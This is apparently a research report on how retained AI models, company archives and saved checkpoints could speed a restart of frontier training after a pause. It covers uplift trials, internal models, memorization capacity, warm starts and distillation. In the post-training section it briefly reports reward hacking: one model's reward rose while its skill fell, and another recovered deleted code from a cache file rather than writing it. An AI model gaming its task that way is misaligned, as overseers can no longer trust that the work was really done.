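A restart team could run many small experiments, and a retained model would help it learn from them quickly. Expensive decisions are harder, because the team has to commit to a large run before getting feedback at that size. Companies still seem to keep such decisions for people. Kanke cites a 2026 assessment in which METR looked at agents inside four frontier companies and saw no sign that any company was leaving its research priorities or budgets to the agents.

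### From good answers to good work

Most of these studies test decisions on paper or in small jobs, but a team restarting AI training would have to turn good advice into a working model. Laboratory biology is a useful comparison because researchers there have tested models both on written questions and with people doing lab work.

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions and, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), left out explicitly hazardous material. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, report that the leading model in the original study outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even in the experts' own specialties. In their own study, novices with access to models scored 27.7%, experts without models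 22.2%, and novices with only the web 5.1%. The scores are low partly because each question requires picking out every correct statement from a list. The experts could look things up but could not ask colleagues, and Collins thinks such conversation matters a great deal.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of novices doing physical laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little lab experience attempted five tasks, with no instruction beyond safety training and a lesson in using language models. Half could use the web and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and half could use only the web. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks.

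So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The group with models got further on 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 68.8% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the others. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that models raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, but the range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes no effect.

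They suggest several reasons why the models' good test scores did not lead to more finished work. Experts wrote the test questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. The models often recommended the wrong materials. Some of the work also depends on manual skill and visual judgement, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Yet growing cells was supposed to be the sort of skill people learn from a mentor, and more than half of the web-only group managed it. Experts may underestimate how much of their craft a beginner can learn alone.

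The gap between getting good answers from a model and getting the work done is probably narrower in software than in the laboratory. A laboratory novice has to describe the experiment to the model and then carry out its advice by hand. An agent can write the training code, run it and read the error messages. It can try again within minutes, and a failed attempt leaves a complete record. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% and the novices with models scored 25.3%. A software project can take the person out of many of the steps, which a laboratory cannot easily do.

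Whoever remains still has to recognize when a model's answer is wrong, even if the model is better than earlier ones. A beginner supervising a training run that fails silently is in much the same position as the novices at the bench, though the beginner might do better with a current model than they did with the models of mid-2025.

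## What companies' internal models know that public models do not

A frontier company's files contain much of what an outsider would have to rediscover, such as the code that trained its last model, the settings that engineers tried and dropped, and reports of what went wrong on the cluster. Almost none of this is in public text, but the company may have trained an internal model, which it uses but has not released, on a lot of it. Such a model could be a better store of expertise than any model the public can download.

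### How private know-how reaches a model

The most direct way to give a model a company's internal knowledge is to continue pre-training it on the company's own code and documents. The model learns to predict these files just as it learned to predict the web. The knowledge is then stored in the weights, so any copy of them contains it.

Reinforcement learning on internal tasks also changes the model's weights. A company might take a bug that an engineer has already fixed, restore the code to just before the fix, and have the model try to fix it. Software runs the company's tests and rewards the attempts that pass. The model could learn habits that suit the company's systems, even if no document describes those habits.

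An agent with access to the company's code repository can also find and read the relevant files when it needs them. Reading them does not change the model's weights, so an agent cut off from the files no longer has the knowledge.

### What Google and Meta have disclosed

According to Google Research's *AI in software engineering at Google*, the company trains models on logs of its engineers' work, including edits, build results and code reviews. Langley (2024) reported in *Google quietly launches internal AI model named 'Goose'* on internal documents describing an employee-only model trained on "25 years of engineering expertise at Google".

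*Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (Kini, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) describes a later model, Gemini for Google, in detail. Google collected about a trillion tokens of internal data, mostly code, code changes, fixes and timelines of what developers did. Some of this data records small failures that nobody would write up. Google's editing software saves snapshots of a developer's files, so if the code fails to build in one snapshot and builds in a later one, the edits in between are a worked example of a repair. Google extracted millions of examples this way without anyone labeling them.

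The first attempt at training on this data went badly. Google started from a finished Gemini model, which learned the internal code but lost much of its general ability. Branching off from an earlier checkpoint and mixing in some of Gemini's original training data recovered most of the loss. The scores are percentages of problems solved:

| Test | Ordinary Gemini | First attempt | Revised method |
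|---|---|---|---|
| Data science | 45.8 | 11.9 | 39.0 |
| Writing code from a description | 74.6 | 36.3 | 70.3 |
| Competitive programming | 16.6 | 1.3 | 12.0 |

In September 2025 Google ran a blind trial with 29,000 developers, giving some Gemini for Google and the others ordinary Gemini. The specialized model needed 23% fewer iterations to do what a developer asked, and the share of its accepted code that survived into the final version was about 17% higher. Ordinary Gemini took more attempts to get Google's build rules and imports right, and some developers looked for ways around the experiment to get the specialized model back.

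Both groups mainly used the models as agents that could edit several files and respond to test results. The difference is therefore a measure of what trained-in knowledge adds for an agent already working among the company's files, but only a rough one, because Kini and colleagues did not compare their model with an ordinary one that had a well-designed search system. They also do not say whether the trillion tokens included the code that trains Gemini, the part that would matter most after a pause.

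Press reports go further than Google's own statements. In April 2026, Android Authority's *Skeptical of AI-coded software?* and The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic* repeated a report by The Information, based on unnamed sources, that Google was relying more on models trained on its own code and could not release those models. heise's *Google forms "Strike Team" to improve its coding AI models* attributes the restriction to trade secrets contained in the models.

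A model's general ability can make up for a lack of private knowledge. In September, Google gave more of its engineers access to Claude Opus 5, although Gemini remained the default (Abdullahi, 2026, *Google Lets Engineers Use Claude for Coding as Gemini Remains the Default*). Claude is very unlikely to have Google's private code in its weights, so some engineers presumably found it good enough without that knowledge.

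Meta has also trained models on internal material. *Leveraging AI for efficient incident response* (2024) describes how Meta further trained a small Llama 2 model on internal wikis, questions and answers, and code, and then on past investigations whose causes engineers already knew. When Meta tested the system on old incidents, its five suggestions included the true cause 42% of the time. Meta also trained Metamate, an assistant for its staff, on internal documents, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Meta Launches Metamate, an AI-Powered Assistant for Internal Teams*.

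The closest documented case to training on internal tasks comes from a Meta memo described in The Information's *How Meta Plans to Close the Gap with Anthropic and OpenAI in Coding*. Meta asked engineers to make at least one code change a week with MetaCode, its coding agent, and encouraged them to correct its mistakes. The memo said their use and feedback had improved the model Muse Spark 1.1. Meta planned to use the corrections to post-train a successor, code-named Watermelon. It could use them for reinforcement learning or as worked examples.

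Frontier companies plausibly also use reinforcement learning on their own research problems. OpenAI has turned 41 of its research bugs into a test, and a company can build training tasks in much the same way. But this is an inference, and Kini and colleagues leave reinforcement learning out of their account of Google's model.

### How much a model can hold

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the capacity of small models by training them on random tokens. Random data has no patterns, so a model can predict it better than chance only by memorizing it. Each sequence had 64 tokens, drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so *N* sequences contain

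*N* × 64 × log₂ 2048 = 704*N* bits

If the trained model gives the whole dataset a probability *p*, a program could use the model to compress the data to −log₂ *p* bits. The amount memorized is the saving:

bits memorized = 704*N* − (−log₂ *p*)

As *N* grows, the amount memorized rises and then levels off. For a model with 6.86 million parameters (or weights), it leveled off at about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 sequences. This is 3.65 bits per parameter, and the average across all the models was close to 3.6.

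At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters could hold 3.6 trillion bits, or 450 gigabytes. Fifty million lines of code, at 40 characters a line, take up about two gigabytes. Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* (2024) gave a lower estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) estimated 0.78 in a different setup. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the likely range at 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

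| Estimate | Bits per parameter | Capacity at a trillion parameters | Copies of the code that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.78 | 98 GB | 49 |
| *Physics of Language Models* | 2 | 250 GB | 125 |
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 450 GB | 225 |

Morris and colleagues measured capacity in models with at most 20 million parameters, so applying their figure to a model with a trillion is a big extrapolation. But even if the lowest estimate in the table were ten times too high, the code would still fit.

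A real model also has to learn from everything else in its training data. Spread over 10 trillion tokens, 3.6 trillion bits is about a third of a bit per token, far too little to store the text word for word. Morris and colleagues found that when a model has more training data than it can memorize, it retains less about each example and relies more on patterns that many examples share. So the main obstacle to learning a fact is how rarely it appears.

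Allen-Zhu and Li got their figure of 2 bits by showing the model each fact 1,000 times. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) tested models on invented facts and found that accuracy rose quickly over the first 300 or so exposures and leveled off at around 1,000. In real training data too, the frequency of a fact strongly predicted whether the open model OLMo could recall it, according to *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025).

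A model trained on a company's files should learn its naming rules well, because they may appear in thousands of those files. The model could easily miss the reason somebody halved the learning rate halfway through a run, which may appear in only one note, even though a restart team is more likely to need that reason than the naming rules.

A company could repeat its files during training. Two gigabytes of code is about 500 million tokens, at four characters each. Repeating all of it 1,000 times while training a model with 100 billion weights would take 6 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10¹¹ = 3 × 10²³ FLOP, only 5% of the 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the full run in the earlier example. But so much repetition might damage the model's other abilities, as Google's first attempt did. It would also be unnecessary, because the company could just keep the files.

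### Keeping the archive as well

If the company keeps its files, including the full code history, experiment records, incident reports and engineers' messages, an agent can look up even a note that somebody wrote only once. The repository argument is therefore stronger for an archive with a capable model to read it than for a model alone, because the archive keeps the rare facts exactly and the model supplies the general skill.

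The archive would also be useful without a model, but a new team would have to find the relevant parts themselves. A million tokens, more than a person can take in at once, is only 0.2% of the code. An agent can search the whole archive, explain unfamiliar code, run it, and compare the results with the logs of the original run. Those logs would also give beginners a record of what a healthy run looks like, which they otherwise lack.

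Meta (2026) tried something close to this on a data-processing pipeline with more than 4,100 files in three programming languages. Its agents did poorly at first, often writing code that compiled but was subtly wrong. They lacked details about the pipeline, such as the fact that two modes used different names for the same operation, or that certain values marked "deprecated" had to stay because older data depended on them.

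Meta then had more than 50 specialized agents go through the files. For each part of the code, they had to find out what it configured, how people usually changed it, what caused failures, what else depended on it, and what knowledge was buried in the comments. They condensed the answers into 59 guides of 25 to 35 lines each, which other agents checked in three rounds. The guides covered more than 50 patterns that, according to Meta, nobody had written down. In a preliminary trial of six tasks, agents with the guides needed about 40% fewer tool calls. Getting guidance on complicated jobs used to take about two days of research and asking engineers, and now took about 30 minutes.

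These results suggest that a good deal of relational tacit knowledge, the kind that people could write down but never did, can be recovered from code. But the trial covered only six tasks, and using fewer tools is not the same as getting more answers right. Meta also still had engineers who knew the pipeline and could recognize a subtle mistake. The patterns the agents found had all left traces in the code, whereas a decision to abandon a run may have left none.

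How a company organizes its archive also matters. OpenAI treats the repository as the "system of record" for its coding agent, but OpenAI's *Harness engineering* reports that putting all the guidance into one big instruction file failed, partly because the file crowded out the task and the documents the agent needed. Short guides that direct the agent to the right files work better. A company expecting a pause would do well to have agents write these guides while its engineers are still there to correct them.

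### What Claude does inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes models working with a frontier company's own code and staff, but does not mention whether Anthropic trains Claude on that code. Claude's share of the company's merged code rose from the low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025 to more than 80% by May 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

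Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. In a March poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat smaller.

In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, because fixing other people's bugs is slow and so much unfamiliar code is hard to keep in mind. A team restarting work with a dispersed company's code would have this problem with all of it.

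Anthropic also runs a research test in which Claude gets code that trains a small model and has to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person takes four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so a real training run would probably speed up less.

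In a more open-ended project, Claude agents looked for ways to train a strong model using supervision from a weaker one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

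To test judgement, a third test used 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, for example while investigating a training run that kept crashing. Anthropic showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which was given the rest of the session, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for Opus 4.5. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Claude would therefore often help a researcher who was going wrong, but the researcher would still have to judge when to ignore its suggestions.

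According to Anthropic, people still choose the problems to work on, judge whether to believe a result and decide when to give up on an approach. They also review code, and this has become a bottleneck because Claude writes it faster than they can read it.

All these figures come from a company with experienced staff and a running pipeline, and a group trying to rebuild that pipeline after a pause would have neither. Suppose a model does four-fifths of a project almost instantly and experienced people do the rest, so the project takes a fifth of the time it used to. If newcomers need five times as long to do the remaining fifth, they will take as long as the experts did without a model. That would still be much faster than newcomers working without one.

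The experts may be losing some of their grasp of the details. One Anthropic employee wrote that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." A pause beginning now might therefore disperse less hands-on knowledge than one beginning in 2024. If the company keeps its logs, more of the work would also be on record, since agents can log every command they run.

### Who would keep the most expertise

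A pause would leave this expertise very unevenly spread. Frontier companies have their archives and, in some cases, models trained on them. They also have models that outsiders cannot use. In October 2026, Google at first limited its new Gemini 4 Carbon to selected cybersecurity defenders (Franzen, 2026, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*). Google planned a broad release later, but a pause could begin first. That April, Anthropic had declined to release Mythos to the public because it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*).

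Companies that publish open-weight models would also be ahead of the people who download them. They usually release the weights without the training data, the pipeline or the records of failed experiments. A company could restart with all of these, while an outsider with the same weights would have to rebuild them from public sources.

It is harder to say whether a group would do better with a company's archive and only an open-weight model, or with a strong internal model and no archive. The archive might be more useful for restarting the same pipeline on similar machines. Meta found that its guides worked with most leading models, and the written instructions in the *AutoTrainess* trials helped the open-weight model more than GPT-5.4. But the archive would be less useful to a group with different chips and software. Much of Google's internal code, for example, depends on storage and scheduling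 systems that only Google has. A group without similar systems would probably do better with the stronger model, because agents with open-weight models fell far behind in Singularity-Bench.

Under the same pause, breakout time could therefore be short for a former frontier company, or for a government that took over its files, and much longer for a group with only public models. The large companies are easy to identify, but copies of their archives would be harder to trace, which matters for any rules on custody of weights. Fifty million lines of code take up a thousandth of the space of a trillion-weight model and would fit on an ordinary phone.

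## Continuing from a saved checkpoint instead of training anew

A retained model could help a restart even if it contained no information about AI training. Its weights are the product of a long, expensive run, and anyone with a copy can continue training where the original engineers stopped. They don't need to know how those engineers cleaned the data or kept thousands of chips running, because the weights already reflect that work. Engineers call this a warm start, as opposed to training from scratch, which begins with random weights.

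### How much computing a checkpoint saves

Written as a formula, the rule of six operations per weight per token is

FLOP ≈ 6 × active weights × tokens

For each token, the chips do one multiplication and one addition per active weight to make the prediction, then about four more operations to work out how to change that weight. A weight is active if the model uses it for that token. Many large models divide most of their weights into groups called experts and use only a few groups per token. The Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token.

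Suppose a company comes out of a pause with a model that has 200 billion active weights and was trained on 40 trillion tokens. The original run took 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Training it on two trillion more tokens would take 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 5% of that. At the chip speed and rent used earlier, the two jobs compare like this:

| | Original run | Two trillion more tokens |
|---|---|---|
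| Chip-hours | 33 million | 1.7 million |
| Time on 10,000 chips | 139 days | 7 days |
| Time on 1,000 chips | 3.8 years | 10 weeks |
| Rent | $83 million to $100 million | $4.2 million to $5 million |

A secret project might manage to hide 1,000 chips. That would be enough to extend the original training run in a few months, but realistically not enough to repeat it.

DeepSeek's published figures agree well with the rule. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.664 million chip-hours. By the rule, the training took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so each chip sustained about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, close to the 4 × 10¹⁴ assumed here.

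### Further pre-training

The simplest way to build on a checkpoint is to continue pre-training it on new text. Besides the weights, this takes a large supply of text, the model's tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) and a training program that fits the model's design. Companies that publish weights usually include the tokenizer and enough code to run the model, but training it across thousands of chips is much harder.

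To resume an old run exactly, engineers also need its optimizer state, the values the optimizer carries from one step to the next. AdamW, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages for each weight. At four bytes each, these take up eight terabytes for a trillion-weight model, four times the size of the weights. Public releases generally leave them out. A new run can start without them because the optimizer builds up new averages as it goes, but engineers have to raise the learning rate gradually at the start.

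DeepSeek made V3.1 by training the original V3 base checkpoint on about 840 billion more tokens, by its own count, mainly to make it better with long documents. This was only 5.7% as many tokens as V3's pre-training used, but they took more compute per token, because the model compares each token with the ones before it, and that work grows with the length of the text. Estimates of compute based on token counts alone leave this work out.

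The extra computing time can be estimated from V3's own, shorter training on long documents, which took 119,000 chip-hours. DeepSeek says that V3.1 used 630 billion tokens in the first phase, ten times as many as V3, and 209 billion in the second, 3.3 times as many. V3 must therefore have used about 126 billion tokens across both phases, and each took about five times as many chip-hours as a token of ordinary pre-training. At that rate, V3.1's extra training would have taken about 790,000 chip-hours, or 30% of V3's pre-training. The true figure is probably lower, because V3.1 spent a larger share of its tokens on the first phase, which used shorter texts.

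### Post-training and reinforcement learning

DeepSeek also used V3 to make R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The company first ran reinforcement learning on the V3 base model to make a trial version, R1-Zero. For R1, it had a partly trained model attempt many problems several times and kept about 600,000 correct answers as training examples. It added about 200,000 examples for other tasks, such as writing and translation. It then fine-tuned the V3 base model on all of them and ran more reinforcement learning.

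*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the cost of all this as 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. That is 5.5% of what V3's pre-training took. The reinforcement learning ran on 512 chips for less than 12 days in total. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Test | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 39.2 | 79.8 |
| Competitive programming (LiveCodeBench) | 36.2 | 65.9 |
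| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 59.1 | 71.5 |
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 42.0 | 49.2 |
| Following format instructions (IFEval) | 86.1 | 83.3 |
| Factual questions in Chinese (C-SimpleQA) | 68.0 | 63.7 |

The comparison slightly understates what the extra training added, because DeepSeek had already used answers from the R1 series in V3's own post-training. But the $294,000 covers only the final runs. It leaves out the cost of staff and of DeepSeek's earlier trials of the method on a model with 30 billion weights. A new team would also have to pay for its own mistakes.

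Besides the weights, this kind of training requires problems whose answers software can check and a reinforcement learning system, which current agents can build on a small scale. Somebody also has to notice when the model is earning rewards without doing the work. In one DeepSeek experiment, the reward for helpful answers kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a model that had to rewrite a deleted function. It instead found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered part of the deleted code.

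### Distillation

In distillation, engineers train a new model (the student) on the outputs of an old one (the teacher). The student can learn from the teacher's written answers or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. Written answers work even if the two models have different designs and tokenizers.

DeepSeek used the 800,000 examples it had collected for R1 to fine-tune six models from other companies, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. The examples averaged about 5,400 tokens, or 4.3 billion in total, and each student went through them two or three times. For the largest student, this comes to at most

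6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.3 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 5.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

which is under 4,000 chip-hours, or about $11,000 in rent. Making the examples had taken 5,000 chip-hours. A university department could pay for both.

The engineers also need a good set of questions, a way to filter out wrong answers, and a pre-trained student model. They need only the teacher's answers, not its weights. During a pause, anyone allowed to ask a strong internal model enough questions could therefore use the answers to improve an open-weight model.

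A student model trained on a teacher model's answers will mostly learn to do what the teacher can do. Keeping only the correct answers helps a little, because they are better than the teacher's average answer. But distillation is still mainly useful to a group that is behind the old frontier and wants to catch up.

### Enlarging and pruning a model

Engineers can also make an old model bigger and keep training it. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (Liew and Kato, 2025) compares two ways of doing this. One is to copy the model's layers and stack the copies on top of the originals. The other is to widen each layer with new neurons, arranged so that the bigger model at first gives the same outputs as the small one. Both methods need code to place the old weights in the new design, plus text and computing power for what amounts to another pre-training run.

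If the model in the earlier example were doubled to 400 billion active weights, training it on 10 trillion more tokens would take 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, half as much as the original run. Training a model of that size from scratch on 40 trillion tokens would take 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Enlarging the existing model would therefore save three-quarters of the computing if 10 trillion tokens are enough. This is uncertain, because Liew and Kato's experiments went no further than a billion weights.

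Engineers can make a model smaller by pruning it, which means removing layers or neurons that contribute little. They then train the rest briefly to repair the damage, often with the original model as the teacher. This requires some training data and a test of which parts matter. A pruned model needs less compute to run, which could help a group with few chips, but it will rarely be better than the original.

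### Cursor and Kimi

DeepSeek made V3 itself, so its engineers already had the skills that a pause would disperse. The American company Cursor instead built on a model that someone else had made. Its AI programming tool is now called Grok Build (Bonifacic 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*).

Cursor's Composer 2, a coding model from March 2026, started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot said it was proud that Kimi had provided "the foundation".

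According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) by the Cursor Research Team, Cursor compared several base models before choosing Kimi. It then continued Kimi's pre-training, mostly on code, and finished with reinforcement learning on programming tasks that imitated real sessions in its product. Cursor ran the tests below with its own harness. The scores are percentages. GPT-5.4 was one of the strongest models at the time.

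| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 | 63.9 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 | 76.8 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 | 66.5 |

Cursor drew CursorBench from its own engineers' work, which partly explains the large gain on that test. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Moonshot had reported 73.0% for Kimi, so Cursor's training may have added very little there. The gain on Terminal-Bench, where Moonshot had reported 50.8% for Kimi, is more convincing.

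Cursor needed much more than the weights. Its engineers wrote their own kernels for low-precision training. With one number format, a faster but less exact method of division made training go wrong after about a hundred steps of reinforcement learning. For the practice tasks, they built a system that could run hundreds of thousands of small virtual machines in each cluster. They also collected the code data, built the tests and made the system recover from hardware faults without stopping. They apparently did without Moonshot's optimizer state, since Moonshot had trained the earlier Kimi K2 with the Muon optimizer and Cursor used AdamW, which stores different quantities.

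Cursor also used far more than 5% of the computing that went into the original model. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), Cursor employee Lee Robinson said that roughly a quarter of Composer 2's pre-training came from the base model and that Cursor had done the rest. Cursor started the next version, Composer 2.5, from the same Kimi checkpoint and used 25 times as many artificially generated tasks. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* puts Cursor's own training at 85% of the computing. If the other 15% was Moonshot's, Cursor used almost six times as much computing to improve the checkpoint as Moonshot had used to make it.

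A checkpoint can save between 15% and 95% of the computing, depending on how much its new owners want to change. Cursor reached the top level in one field without ever having pre-trained such a large model from scratch. But its staff were skilled at training and had already released two earlier models, so its success doesn't show that beginners could do the same.

### Where warm starts fall short

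A warm start inherits the old model's design, though engineers can change parts of it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how DeepSeek gave a version of V3.1 a new attention mechanism, the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones. A small added component scores the earlier tokens, and the model uses only a selection of them. DeepSeek fitted this into the existing weights with only further training. Cursor likewise added new layers to Kimi that predict several tokens ahead, which makes the model run faster. Changing the number of layers or their width is a bigger change, and much of the saving disappears if the new design can reuse little of the old weights.

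The tokenizer is also awkward to replace. A model has a separate set of weights for each token in its vocabulary. If a new tokenizer splits text differently, many of those weights no longer match any token, and the model has to learn new ones. Someone continuing from a checkpoint would probably keep the old tokenizer, even if it handled some languages or kinds of code badly.

Further training also helps less when the base model has already had a lot of it. Liew and Kato measured this in more than 450 training runs. They gave small models an initial round of pre-training, then either trained them further on code or mathematics or enlarged them. The final error fitted this formula:

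*L* = *A* × *D*₁^(−*a*) × *D*₂^(−*b* + *c* ln *D*₁) + *E*

Here *D*₁ is the number of tokens in the original training and *D*₂ the number in the second stage. The other letters are positive constants, and *E* is the error that no amount of training removes. With a larger *D*₁, the second stage starts from a lower error, but the exponent on *D*₂ is closer to zero, so each extra token helps less. Doubling the second stage would cut the removable error by 6.7% if the exponent were −0.10, but by 3.4% if it were −0.05.

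Oddly, the formula implies that after enough second-stage training, a base model with more original training ends up worse than one with less. The two terms with *D*₁ combine into *D*₁^(*c* ln *D*₂ − *a*), and the exponent becomes positive once ln *D*₂ is greater than *a*/*c*. Liew and Kato looked for this effect in very long runs, but the differences were too small to separate from noise. They did find that heavily trained models had larger gradients in the second stage, meaning that small changes to the weights had bigger effects on the error. This may be why such models are harder to improve.

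A model trained from scratch can also overtake an enlarged one. Liew and Kato doubled the size of a model with half a billion weights and compared it with a new model of the same final size. The enlarged model was better at first, but its progress slowed, and the new model passed it after enough training tokens. A group in a hurry should therefore enlarge the old model, but one with plenty of chips and time may do better to start again.

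Further training can also damage what the model already does well, as Google found when it first trained Gemini on its internal code. R1's losses on format instructions and Chinese facts were much milder. The usual remedy, which Google used, is replay, which means mixing in some of the original training data. Liew and Kato tried a mixture with 25% old data, but the gains from further training still shrank in the same way. A company that kept its original data can replay it, but a group with only downloaded weights would have to use public text instead and hope it was similar enough.

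### Reaching the old frontier and passing it

A restarter's starting point depends mainly on which checkpoint it has. A group with the finished weights of a frontier model is at the old frontier as soon as it loads them onto enough chips. If it has only the base model, it still has to do the post-training. Judging by DeepSeek's costs, this takes a small fraction of the original computing, though frontier companies may now spend a much larger share on it. A group with an open-weight model starts some months behind the old frontier. Composer 2 is evidence that such a group could catch up in one field, such as programming, if it had good data and a lot of chips.

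Surpassing the old frontier in every area would probably take a new large training run, because a model of fixed size gains less and less from more training. *EvoLM* (2025) found that, for models of up to 4 billion weights, results after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning levelled off as pre-training grew, and the longest pre-training may have made them worse. At that point, using a bigger model helped more than adding tokens. With 160 billion tokens of pre-training and the same fine-tuning, a 4-billion-weight model scored 26.4% on problems like those it had trained on, compared with 14.2% for a 1-billion-weight model.

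Cursor made a similar decision. When it announced a partnership with SpaceX, Cursor said that a lack of computing had held back its training. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026, according to Cursor. With SpaceX's chips available, Cursor chose not to build its next large model on Kimi. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reported that the company was training this model from scratch, with ten to twenty times as much computing as its earlier ones. Cursor did not say why it did not start from an existing checkpoint, but it wanted a significantly larger model.

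The new model was almost certainly Grok 4.5, and the old one helped make it. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says that groups of agents built and tested the practice tasks for reinforcement learning, including some that would have taken hundreds of engineers months. Engineers still specified each problem and how to check the answer. SpaceX's AI team also trained the model jointly with Cursor, so this was not a case of newcomers restarting training.

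If training restarted after a pause, a run with ten times the compute of the 200-billion-weight example would take 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 139 days on 100,000 chips. Even with the checkpoint, developers would still need people who can operate a cluster of that size.

A group might not need such a run if it wanted to pass the old frontier in only one skill. Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. Cursor tested this with Composer 2 by giving it several attempts at each problem. During training, the share of problems it solved at least once rose along with its average score, so it seems to have learned to solve some problems it could not solve before. If the same is true of dangerous skills, such as breaking into computer systems, a group could pass the old frontier in one of them without new pre-training,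 and a pause that capped only pre-training would not stop it.

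## How retained models age

A model's weights do not decay, but software and chips keep changing. A model's training data includes little or nothing from after its knowledge cutoff. If a company keeps a model with a December 2026 cutoff through a ten-year pause, the model will have to write code for libraries and chips it has never seen. One objection to the repository argument is that the model would be too out of date to help by then.

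A model's knowledge cutoff is less exact than the date its company publishes. *Dated Data* (2024) measures cutoffs by giving a model newspaper articles from successive months and checking when its predictions of the text get worse. For several older models this happened in early 2020, when the web crawls in their training data ended. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares stated and measured dates. For Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic gives January 2025, the model answered April 2024, and the test placed the last drop in its knowledge at December 2024. Models often give a date that is too early, probably because people keep writing about a month's events for years, so the training data has little about the last months before a cutoff. A retained model's knowledge would therefore be especially weak on the training methods that companies adopted just before a pause.

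### What moves on and what stands still

A retained model's knowledge of training methods, software libraries and chips would go out of date at different speeds. If frontier training stops, nobody can try out new methods at full scale, so the model's knowledge of how to run a frontier training job would stay close to current. Researchers working below the cap might find better optimizers or data mixtures that the model would not know about, but a team that only wants to get back to the old frontier would not need them.

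People would still be allowed to train small models and run existing ones during a pause, so they would keep updating libraries such as PyTorch and buying faster chips. After a long pause, most of a retained model's knowledge of how to train models would still apply, but the model might not be able to write working code for the libraries and chips then in use.

### Software newer than the training data

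*When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test. It collected 270 changes that popular Python libraries had made after the models' cutoffs, and asked 11 models to write a short program using each new or changed function. When the models got only a brief note about the change, they tried to follow it in 75% of attempts, and 43% of those programs ran. When they also got the function's documentation, they tried to follow the change in 93% of attempts, and 66% of those programs ran. The documentation therefore raised the share of all attempts that followed the change and ran from about 32% to 62%. Telling the models to reason first and then check their own code raised the share of change-following programs that ran from 66% to 74%.

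The models had more trouble with functions whose parameters had changed than with entirely new ones. With documentation, 58% of the programs for changed functions ran, compared with 64% for new functions, perhaps because what the models had learned about the old versions interfered. Most of the models were small and had 2023 cutoffs, and they could not run their code before submitting it, so a current agent would probably do considerably better.

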